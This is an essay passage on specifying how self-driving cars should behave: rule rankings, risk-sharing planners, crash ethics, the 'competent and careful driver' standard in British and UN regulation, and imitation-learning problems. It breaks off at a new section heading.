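| Ranking, most important first | Paths, best first |
| --- | --- |
| Cyclist, line, delay | Wait, wide pass, close pass |
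| Cyclist, delay, line | Wide pass, wait, close pass |
| Delay, cyclist, line | Close pass, wide pass, wait |
| Cyclist first, line and delay unranked | Close pass is worst; the other two have no order |

Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021), in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, applied the ranking in the top row to a scenario with a parked car in a narrow lane. The best path was for the self-driving car to stop indefinitely. They call this a logical consequence of the specification and advise a developer who dislikes it to change the ranking or the scores. Requiring a smaller gap at lower speed, for example, could let the car pass slowly without leaving its lane. That change would not help behind the van, because the car cannot pass it without crossing the line.

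In the last row, the ranking doesn't decide between the wide pass and waiting. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. The wide pass scores worse on the line rule, and waiting scores worse on the delay rule. The only rules ranked above these two are the collision and cyclist rules, on which the paths tie, so neither path is at least as good as the other. The planner may choose either, and a tester has to accept both. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a specification should leave open the details that nobody cares about, but people do care about this choice. One company's cars could block the street while another's drove into the oncoming lane, and both would pass verification.

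Leaving two rules unranked is different from giving them equal rank. A developer can combine equally ranked rules into a single weighted score, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that ordinary weighted planners in effect put all the rules at one rank. Suppose each metre over the line counts as much as w seconds of delay, and the car picks the option with the lower score. The wide pass scores w + 6 and a one-minute wait scores 60, so the car passes if w is below 54. Somebody still has to choose w, but a very long delay can now justify a small incursion. A strict ranking doesn't allow this kind of trade-off. In the third row of the table, for example, saving one second outweighs half a metre of the cyclist's space. With weights, however, enough saved time could outweigh a greater chance of hitting someone, which is a good reason to give human safety its own rank.

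NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups, including rules that rarely apply, such as not scaring farm animals.

### What a ranking does not settle

Censi and colleagues also tested their planner when a collision was unavoidable. While running at 9.5 m/s, it received data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more distance for braking. They then gave avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, a ranking they equate with the idea behind RSS. The planner now kept to its lane and hit the vehicle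 that was driving on the wrong side. This collision was faster but left the car in a better legal position.

When outcomes are uncertain, a rulebook needs a tolerated level of risk for each rule as well as a ranking of the rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a car travelling at 15 m/s with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car keeps its speed, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone who steps out. If it brakes gently, any impact is slower, at about 13 m/s, but the chance rises to 1 in 100 because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross. Braking hard or moving a metre out of the lane avoids a collision altogether. The ranking puts pedestrians first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort. A developer who tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting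 a pedestrian will still prefer keeping speed, because it breaks no other rule. One who doesn't will choose between braking hard and moving out of the lane, depending on how much deviation from the lane is acceptable. Gentle braking ranks best under some risk measures that focus on the severity of the worst cases.

Such conflicts already arise on real roads. A Waymo car swerved out of its lane when a scooter rider fell into the road in front of it, and a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues cite both cases in *ScenicRules* (2026) and interpret the Tesla's path as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

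They also compared their own ranking with human judgements about pairs of paths in 92 traffic scenarios. The ranking agreed with the aggregate human preference in 80.9% of cases, compared with about 84% for the typical individual annotator. Re-ranking the groups of rules separately for each scenario raised the ranking's agreement to about 86%, but some of that gain was bound to occur because the same answers were used to fit the ranking and to score it. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard ranking favoured a lane change to restore the gap, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had come close to it themselves.

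This is awkward for Collin and colleagues, who consider fixed priorities across all scenarios a merit of rulebooks. They could reply that the ranking was fine but the list of rules was too short, because it did not distinguish gaps the car closes from gaps other people close. But a developer who adds a rule for each such case is listing exceptions again.

### Harm to people

Putting human safety first does not help when every path endangers somebody. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used an online game to ask the public about such cases. In each session, a player saw 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car could not avoid killing one of two groups, and chose which one. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.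 The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other factors, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters and found that the preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Players from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

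The players chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries' populations, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as decisive. In the dilemmas, players also knew who was a child and who would die, which a car's sensors and prediction software cannot establish with certainty.

A year before these results appeared, Germany's official Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had rejected one of the strongest preferences. Its report to the federal transport minister, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out twenty rules. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission conceded that damage to property can also hurt people, for example if a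 road tanker spills its load, but kept the rule because it was feasible and would prevent the most harm in most cases. Under Rule 8, nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under Rule 5, designers should keep cars from getting into such situations.

Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The argument for this exception is that the programming is chosen before any crash, when nobody knows who the victims will be. If it lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest at that time, including the people it later harms. The commission compared this to vaccination. But once the people are identifiable, sacrificing one to save several treats that person as a mere instrument. The commission did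 not reach a consensus on cases where several people are already in danger and the car can only affect how many die.

The condition that everyone benefits equally is hard to meet. If cars steer away from groups and towards single pedestrians, people who usually walk alone will gain less than people who usually walk in groups, and may be worse off than before.

In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving prohibited systems from weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

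### Whether crash dilemmas are the right model

Many philosophers think this debate started from the wrong example, the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people onto one. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that programming a car differs from this in several ways. Programmers have only probabilities for the results of each choice, which the bystander knows for certain. Companies and regulators decide years ahead for a whole fleet and have time to consult others, while the bystander must decide alone and at once. The trolley problem also leaves out who is to blame for the danger and who will be legally liable, both of which matter in a real crash.

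Johannes Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) adds that the assumptions of a crash dilemma are hard to reconcile. The car must have too little control to avoid killing someone but enough to choose the victim. Himmelreich also thinks that crash dilemmas lead people to look for the morally correct answer when they need a political procedure for living with disagreement. Ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view, deserve more attention because cars will meet them constantly.

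Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree in advance on how to handle crash dilemmas, however rare they turn out to be. This supports having some rule, but a simple default might be enough. The survey article *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports a finding that people prefer the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, even when another action would produce more well-being. A developer could adopt this default without deciding whose life counts for more.

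A better reply accepts most of the criticism. Moving a car half a metre further from a cyclist shifts some risk from the cyclist to the passengers and anyone coming the other way. A single pass will almost certainly hurt nobody, but over millions of passes the choice of gap and speed affects how many people are injured and which ones. The moral question in the trolley problem, about who should bear harm for whose benefit, therefore arises in everyday driving as well as in imagined brake failures.

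### A planner that shares out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that makes this distribution explicit. The planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. The estimate ignores age and gender.

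The planner first sets aside any path whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum, as long as an acceptable alternative exists. In one of their illustrations, overtaking a cyclist is too risky, so the car stays behind. Among the remaining paths it chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If no acceptable path exists, only risk counts. The risk cost is:

**b × average + e × inequality + m × worst harm − b × responsibility**

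| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Average | The mean risk over all road users |
| Inequality | The mean difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Worst harm | The greatest harm that any possible collision would cause, whatever its probability, with an exponent that can shrink it |
| Responsibility | A share of the risk to road users who helped to create the danger |
| b, e, m | Weights that somebody has to choose |

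The van shows how the terms can disagree. Suppose the risks, in serious injuries per ten million passes, are as follows:

| | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average | Inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close pass | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Wide pass | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 | 0.7 |

A planner that minimised only the average would choose the close pass, which is worse for the cyclist. With the inequality term included, it would choose the wide pass when e is more than an eighth of b. Adding the worst-harm term might reverse the result again, because a head-on crash could be the most harmful possibility and its low probability would not reduce that term.

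The responsibility term gives slightly less weight to people who break traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road and relying on the car to stop. It also assigns some responsibility to drivers of heavy vehicles, however they behave. Geisslinger and colleagues never let the reduction reach 100%, since that would give the person no weight at all. They acknowledge that the term cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

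Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios with b, e and m equal, alongside a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Their planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to significantly less. In the simulated crashes, however, the total harm to other road users was similar under both planners. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. They left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

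The test therefore shows that the cost function redistributes calculated risk as intended. Whether it would reduce injuries depends on how accurate the risk estimates are, and in this version they reflected only uncertainty about where other road users would go. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same average, equality and worst-harm terms to train a driving system by trial and error, but someone must still choose their weights.

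### Who sets the ranking

A planner cannot run without these priorities, so developers set them unless someone else does. Censi and colleagues, who were developers, think engineers should not choose the most important ones. They want the rules and priorities for safety and liability to be set by national or global regulations after public debate, with the rest left to manufacturers. Singapore has moved some way in this direction. Collin and colleagues report that its 2019 technical guidance recommends a hierarchy of rules for cases where traffic laws conflict. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write a base rulebook for judging journeys afterwards, and developers would add their own measures of risk for planning.

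The customer could also decide. Geisslinger and colleagues leave their weights open and suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different ones. But passengers have an incentive to choose a car that protects them, however much that endangers others. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to judge dilemmas as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and found that the preferred action depended strongly on the role. A strong objection to letting owners choose their cars' settings is that the cyclist beside the van has no say in the settings of a passing car.

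Public opinion could guide a regulator instead. Awad and colleagues do not think public preferences should settle policy, but they hold that neither engineers nor ethicists should decide alone, because people will reject cars whose principles they find unacceptable. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a hybrid approach that combines lay intuitions with expert judgement. The German commission set limits that public support cannot override, such as the ban on ranking people by age. It was also wary of the state prescribing a "correct" ethical choice for life-and-death situations, which it thought could become paternalistic.

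The division of labour that Censi and colleagues propose is the most workable of these, but a regulator that fixes only the order of the rules leaves much of the distribution of risk to the manufacturer. Almost everyone puts human safety first, but in the examples above the car's path also depended on numbers lower in the ranking, which the manufacturer would choose, such as the 1.5-metre gap, the tolerated chance of a collision and the weight on inequality. Britain's draft safety principles do address how road users should share risk, but British and United Nations rules rely mainly on a different kind of standard, the driving of a competent and careful human.

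## A careful human driver as the standard

Regulators have mostly referred to a kind of person rather than write a complete list of rules or a complete ranking of aims. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and a regulation that the United Nations adopted in June 2026 both require a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. British law already uses this benchmark to judge whether people drive safely, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains.

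A careful driver already knows what to do about a broken-down van or a funeral procession, so the regulator doesn't have to foresee either. But this driver is hypothetical, so nobody can measure their driving until somebody defines who they are.

### Four drivers and a child

People who compare self-driving cars with humans can mean at least four kinds of driver. The average driver is a statistic covering everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The unimpaired driver is sober, awake and watching the road, but isn't necessarily cautious. The competent and careful driver also allows for what might happen, for example by slowing down beside parked cars that could hide a child. The ideal driver reacts almost instantly and makes no mistakes, which no human can do.

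Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked car on a street with a 30 mph limit, and freezes in the path of an approaching car. All four drivers brake at 7 m/s². With invented but plausible speeds and reaction times, the results are:

| Driver | Approach speed | Reaction time | Child appears 20 m ahead | Child appears 10 m ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 30 mph | 1.5 s | Hits child at 30 mph | Hits child at 30 mph |
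| Unimpaired | 30 mph | 1 s | Hits child at 21 mph | Hits child at 30 mph |
| Competent and careful | 20 mph | 1 s | Stops 5 m short | Hits child at 18 mph |
| Ideal | 20 mph | 0.2 s | Stops 12 m short | Stops 2 m short |

Suppose a self-driving car hits the child at 15 mph. If the child appeared 20 metres ahead, the car did better than the average and unimpaired drivers, but it fails the competent and careful standard because a competent and careful driver would have stopped. If the child appeared 10 metres ahead, the car meets that standard too, and only the ideal driver would have done better.

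The careful driver and the unimpaired driver react equally fast. At 20 metres, the careful driver saves the child by having slowed down before the child appeared. A test that begins when the child appears and starts both drivers at the same speed would show no difference between them.

The ideal driver is less useful as a standard than it looks, because somebody would have to decide how much delay is acceptable. A car can avoid hitting almost any child if it goes slowly enough, so a driver who cared only about avoiding collisions would crawl past every parked car. Rulebooks were meant to make this kind of choice explicit. Custom and the courts have already made it for the careful driver, at least roughly.

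Britain's law commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on slightly different standards before their January 2022 report. A car could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The second standard resembles the aim of RSS, since it is about blame and requires little of a driver when somebody else makes the mistake. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), all the respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about everything else.

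### The United Nations clause

GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation of June 2026 as UN Regulation No. 185 and records a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate international agreement. The British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027. The clause, which the Department for Transport quotes, opens with "As a general concept" and requires the system to be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) shortened this to "a competent human driver". Omitting "careful" matters more than it seems to, because in the example it was care that saved the child at 20 metres.

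The clause's opening words describe a general concept, not a threshold that a car can pass or fail. Japan's representative told UN delegates in March 2026 that the new rules rely less on strict tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch, according to the session reports with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

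The guidance therefore supplies some of the detail. Under the wording proposed in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is and how they apply the idea, allowing for national differences. They may use one approach or combine several, and no approach is presumed to be better. If they use data on human drivers, they have to select, process and interpret it appropriately.

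Britain had proposed similar text in May 2026, and UNECE lists the two kinds of approach the proposal named. In the reference-driver approach, the manufacturer compares the car with a real or modelled driver in the same situation. In the behaviour-based approach, it works out what careful drivers do and checks that the car does it too. The two approaches can give different results. For example, a car that follows more closely than a careful person would, but reacts in a tenth of the time, might perform better than the reference driver and still fail the behavioural check.

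Leaving the choice open is reasonable because nobody has yet shown which method works best. But it lets two manufacturers satisfy the same clause with different reference drivers. A manufacturer whose reference driver passes the parked cars at 30 mph has set itself an easier test than one whose driver slows to 20. An approval authority can challenge the easier choice, but the guidance gives it no figure to support the challenge. The guidance was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

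### Britain's ten principles

Britain chose the behavioural approach. The Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must take into account when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026. In shortened form, the draft says that self-driving vehicles should:

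1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
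9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

The department had asked for evidence in 2025 on what careful and competent driving is. It received 80 responses and reports that "no clear definition" emerged. Respondents tended to list behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, obeying the law and braking smoothly. Members of the public did the same in six workshops. They often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than an average driver. The department sorted the behaviours into five themes, wrote principles to cover them, and added two, the ninth and tenth, that apply only to machines.

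Some people had suggested a numerical benchmark instead, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one, mainly because it has to authorise a vehicle before the vehicle has driven much in Britain. Trials will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time, and collision counts become available only after the decision. The benchmark would also have to vary with the type of road, and police collision records are unreliable in some areas.

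These are sound reasons for not making authorisation depend on a collision rate. But the behaviours in the draft are hardly easier to measure. The third principle calls for action that is "safe, timely and contextually appropriate", and the fourth for "safe margins". These phrases have the same problem as "safe distance" in the Vienna Convention. The first principle would also leave a car stuck behind the broken-down van if a tester applied it strictly. The draft has no guidance on how to weigh it against the others.

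Two of the principles add something definite. The sixth limits how developers may distribute risk. If a planner lowered total injuries by passing closer to cyclists, its developers would have to show that it had not disproportionately raised the cyclists' risk. Under the tenth, any data from human drivers used for comparison should come from comparable places, and from people who were unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the traffic rules. That could exclude many drivers, since most of the vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues checked on German motorways broke at least one formal rule.

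British and Dutch officials have tried to make the standard usable by relying on the expertise of driving examiners. British driving-test and vehicle-approval officials adapted the examiners' framework into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Both approaches support the view that experts can recognise bad driving even when no exact rule prohibits it. But an examiner sees only what happens on the test route, and few test drives include an emergency such as a child running out from behind a van. Regulators and companies have turned to simulated drivers for those cases.

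### A careful driver in equations

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive within a lane on motorways. One of its annexes describes two mathematical models of a driver, either of which can represent a competent and careful human. A tester simulates the same traffic situation twice, once with the automated system and once with the model driver. If the model driver avoids a crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too.

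The first model handles a cut-in, where a vehicle in the next lane moves across in front, as follows:

1. It ignores the other vehicle as long as that vehicle stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its lane.
2. Once the vehicle drifts further, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below two seconds.
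4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there.

Because its delay is fixed at 1.15 seconds, the model reacts no sooner to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane is 0.85 metres from the line. If it drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it has moved 0.95 metres by the time the model can brake and is just crossing the line. At 1.5 m/s, it has moved 2.1 metres and is mostly in the other lane.

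The second model predicts whether the two vehicles' paths will meet and brakes in proportion to the danger, without such fixed thresholds. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² for a risk that is building and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that had filmed more than 3,000 volunteers during their everyday driving. In each one, a slower vehicle cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements, removed the volunteer's braking and let the model drivers respond instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

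| | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed when the other vehicle moved sideways fast, as its fixed delay would suggest. The second sometimes braked with little reason to. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and in one it responded to a vehicle still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not competent and careful and that the second seems overly careful. A system that only matched the first could be dangerous. Used as the standard, the second could cause a good system to fail, because the model might avoid a crash that no careful human could have foreseen.

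Two-thirds of the volunteers in the sample were under 35, and the researchers think the group were probably average drivers or slightly worse. That makes the first model's late braking look worse, since a careful driver should have done better than they did.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. The difficult part of building such a model is deciding when the driver's reaction starts. In a laboratory, the clock starts when a light comes on, but on a street the evidence arrives in pieces. A ball might roll out from between two parked cars, then a foot might show under a bumper before a child appears.

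*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the solution that Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022. They model a driver who has expectations about what others will do and revises them as surprising evidence comes in. Response time is measured from the first surprising evidence of something that needs a response, and the driver responds as more evidence builds up. Unlike the fixed delay in the first UN model, this accounts for urgency, because a violent swerve provides surprising evidence faster than a slow drift.

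*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo uses the NIEON model. The company runs its system and NIEON through a library of situations in which somebody else does something surprising and the car has to respond. It groups these situations by the type of conflict and the other party, such as a cyclist, and requires its system to do at least about as well as NIEON in each group. It doesn't require this in every situation, partly because NIEON has an unfair advantage. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, while a real driver has to pick one.

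Kusano and colleagues say that no real driver performs at NIEON's level, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. NIEON is the unimpaired driver from the four above, with attention that never lapses. It is a demanding standard for reactions, but the test begins with somebody else's surprising move, so we can learn little from it about whether the car was driving carefully enough beforehand.

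Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo also distinguish avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once the conflict exists. They measured the second in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026). They reconstructed real fatal crashes in simulation and replaced the road user who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move, first with NIEON and then with Waymo's system. Across 16 such conflicts, NIEON avoided ten of the crashes, made five less severe and did not help in one. It removed 84% of the risk of serious injury, and Waymo's system removed 93%. Waymo's system left a lower risk than NIEON in all 16.

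This is good evidence that an attentive driver would have prevented most of the harm, and that Waymo's system can respond even better. It is weaker evidence about the system's overall safety, because there were only sixteen cases and Waymo built both the car and the benchmark. Kusano and colleagues had already reported the 84% figure in 2022, so at least that part of the work predates its publication by several years.

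The choice of cases matters more. Every case was a fatal crash, so almost any attentive substitute driver would have done better. Olleja and colleagues had the reverse problem, because every volunteer in their sample had avoided a crash and a model driver could only match them or do worse. A fairer version of either test would include both crashes and avoided crashes, along with ordinary situations that people handle easily but a machine might not.

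### Arguments against a human standard

Before the UN adopted its clause, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US federal vehicle safety regulator that the clause's comparison with a hypothetical driver was acceptable as a general concept but insufficient without objective criteria. This vagueness is a bigger problem in the United States than in Europe, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in afterwards. If the standard has no measurable criteria, a company can certify that it has met the standard and nobody can easily show otherwise.

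Courts have applied the same words to human drivers for years, but this only partly answers the sceptic, because a court judges one incident after it has happened, while an approval authority has to judge millions of journeys in advance. A better reply is that people can use the broad standard to correct an exact one. Olleja and colleagues did this when they criticised the models in Regulation 157 by asking whether a competent and careful driver would really brake that late or that early. Their question would make no sense if the models' equations defined the competent and careful driver. This counts against the sceptic's claim that every judgement of driving depends on an exact specification, though the sceptic can fairly answer that the researchers also relied on exact measurements of when 38 people braked.

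Errors that no human would make are harder to deal with. If a car brakes violently on an empty road because it has mistaken a sign for a vehicle, everyone can agree afterwards that a careful driver would not have done so, but the standard does not help anyone find the error beforehand. Situations drawn from human crashes contain the mistakes that humans make. Waymo's collision tests leave out equipment failures, such as a broken sensor, which the company examines by other methods.

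This objection applies to the British draft. The Department for Transport reasons that if vehicles show the behaviours of careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. The inference works fairly well for people, because someone who reliably notices pedestrians in a driving test will probably notice one in a costume. An automated system may not generalise in the same way. It could show every behaviour on the list in testing and still have a rare fault that makes the fleet less safe than such drivers.

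The objection also shows that the standard is ambiguous, because it could apply to a fleet's overall safety or to its behavior in each case. Suppose a fleet avoids ten crashes that careful drivers would have had, and causes one that any careful driver would have avoided. The fleet is safer overall, so on a natural reading it satisfies the UN clause, but it fails a test of whether the car behaved carefully in each case. Waymo's use of groups is a compromise. It prevents a good overall average from hiding a bad result with cyclists, for example, but a bad result within a group can still go unnoticed.

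Others object that this standard is too low. According to the Department for Transport's summary of the 2025 responses, several people argued that the public expects far more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, as it does of trains and aircraft. Consumer Reports found in December 2024 that 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for self-driving vehicles than for ordinary ones, and only 3% wanted looser ones.

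The department replies that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could save lives. The second point is weak, because the department itself says nobody has clearly defined the careful and competent driver either. The argument about delay is stronger, but it assumes that the vehicles are safer than the drivers they would replace. Its evidence for that is mainly Waymo's American crash record, and the department concedes that other operators may differ.

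A fixed human standard also takes no account of what machines can do. A car that hit the child at 15 mph because its developer had chosen cheaper sensors would still have done better than the careful driver, even if better sensors would have let it stop for the child at 10 metres. In comments on draft European rules, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, asked for the minimum level of safety to become stricter over time, with periodic reviews. A regulator could then start with the careful human and raise the requirement as the technology improves, though each increase would need a measurable definition, which the first version still lacks.

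## Driving learned from data, and objectives that say the wrong thing

One way to get a car to drive like a careful person is to record people driving and train a neural network to imitate them. A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which training changes step by step to reduce a measured error. Nobody writes the resulting driving rules. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of an AI model from ISO/PAS 8800, the standard that covers AI in road vehicles. Under this definition, a model produces its output "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

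Developers choose what the training measures, such as how well the network matches people's labels on examples, how closely it copies a human driver, or how much reward it receives for good outcomes. This measure takes the place of the specification, and a mistake in it can become a mistake in the car's driving.

### Labels in place of definitions

A network learns to detect pedestrians from many thousands of images in which annotators have drawn boxes around the pedestrians. It never receives a definition of a pedestrian. Labelling instructions may say what to do about a person pushing a bicycle or sitting in a wheelchair, but annotators must judge for themselves whether to label a shop dummy on the pavement or a child inside a cardboard box as a pedestrian. The network then extrapolates to cases that no annotator saw. Hart's problem of open texture remains, but now nobody can look up how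 the system resolves a doubtful case.

Testing may not reveal a bad choice about what to label. Developers usually test a network on labelled images that they kept out of the training. If the instructions told annotators to leave out people in wheelchairs, the test labels will be wrong in the same way, and verification against them won't count it as an error when the network ignores those people.

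Nolte and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a car approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car behaves dangerously if it continues in its lane too fast to stop in time. They trace this behaviour to a missing specification, because nobody had stated that the car's surroundings include hidden areas where people may be. Drawing more accurate boxes around visible people would not have helped. One remedy is to add a behavioural competency for responding to road users the car cannot yet see. For a learned system, this also requires a training set that contains labelled hidden areas.

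Some newer models also train on written reasons for what a driver did, and reasons are harder to label than objects. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA about its driving model of the same name, criticises earlier datasets of such reasons. Some labels gave "sunny weather" as a cause of the car's behaviour. Others cited events that happened after the behaviour they were meant to explain, because the labelling process had used the whole video clip.

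*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose language model, to mark which objects in 3,189 traffic scenes were affecting the car. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the results. Most corrections changed whether an object was marked as a cause, typically because the model had marked something that was merely visible.

### Imitation and compounding error

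In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, engineers record what a driver saw and did, and train a network to produce the same steering and braking from the same images. The specification is "do what the driver did". This can capture behaviour that is hard to write down, such as edging forward at a busy junction to show that you intend to go, but it also copies bad habits. A perfect clone of the German motorway traffic that Maierhofer and colleagues checked would break the rules as often as those drivers did.

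An imperfect clone is also prone to compounding error. Suppose it steers slightly too far to the right. The car is now nearer the kerb than the human driver ever was, so the network has few examples of what to do there. Its next decision is likely to be worse and to take the car further from anything in the data.

A simple calculation shows how much recovery matters. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each decision and T the number of decisions. A driver who corrects every mistake immediately makes εT bad decisions on average. If the first mistake instead spoils every later decision, the average is about εT²/2, as long as εT is small. With ten decisions a second and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the results are:

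| Length of drive | Recovers immediately | Never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One minute (600 decisions) | 0.06 bad decisions | About 18 |
| Two minutes (1,200 decisions) | 0.12 bad decisions | About 70 |

The two drivers make a first mistake equally often, so a test that scores single decisions on recorded data would not tell them apart. The effect also occurs in practice. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a vehicle trained by behavioral cloning that could not reliably avoid obstacles that differed in type or position from those in its training data. Its errors could then grow because it had never learned to recover.

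The best-known remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works as follows:

1. A human drives, and the recording trains a first version of the network.
2. That version drives, and engineers record the situations it gets into.
3. The human says what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Engineers add these answers to the data, retrain the network and repeat.

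The paper tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. The method ran for 20 rounds, each adding one lap of about 1,000 examples. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the method led to fewer failed laps than behavioural cloning.

Falling off is harmless in a game. On a road, step 2 means letting a partly trained network drive into dangerous situations, so developers need a safety driver or a simulator.

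### Copying the wrong cause

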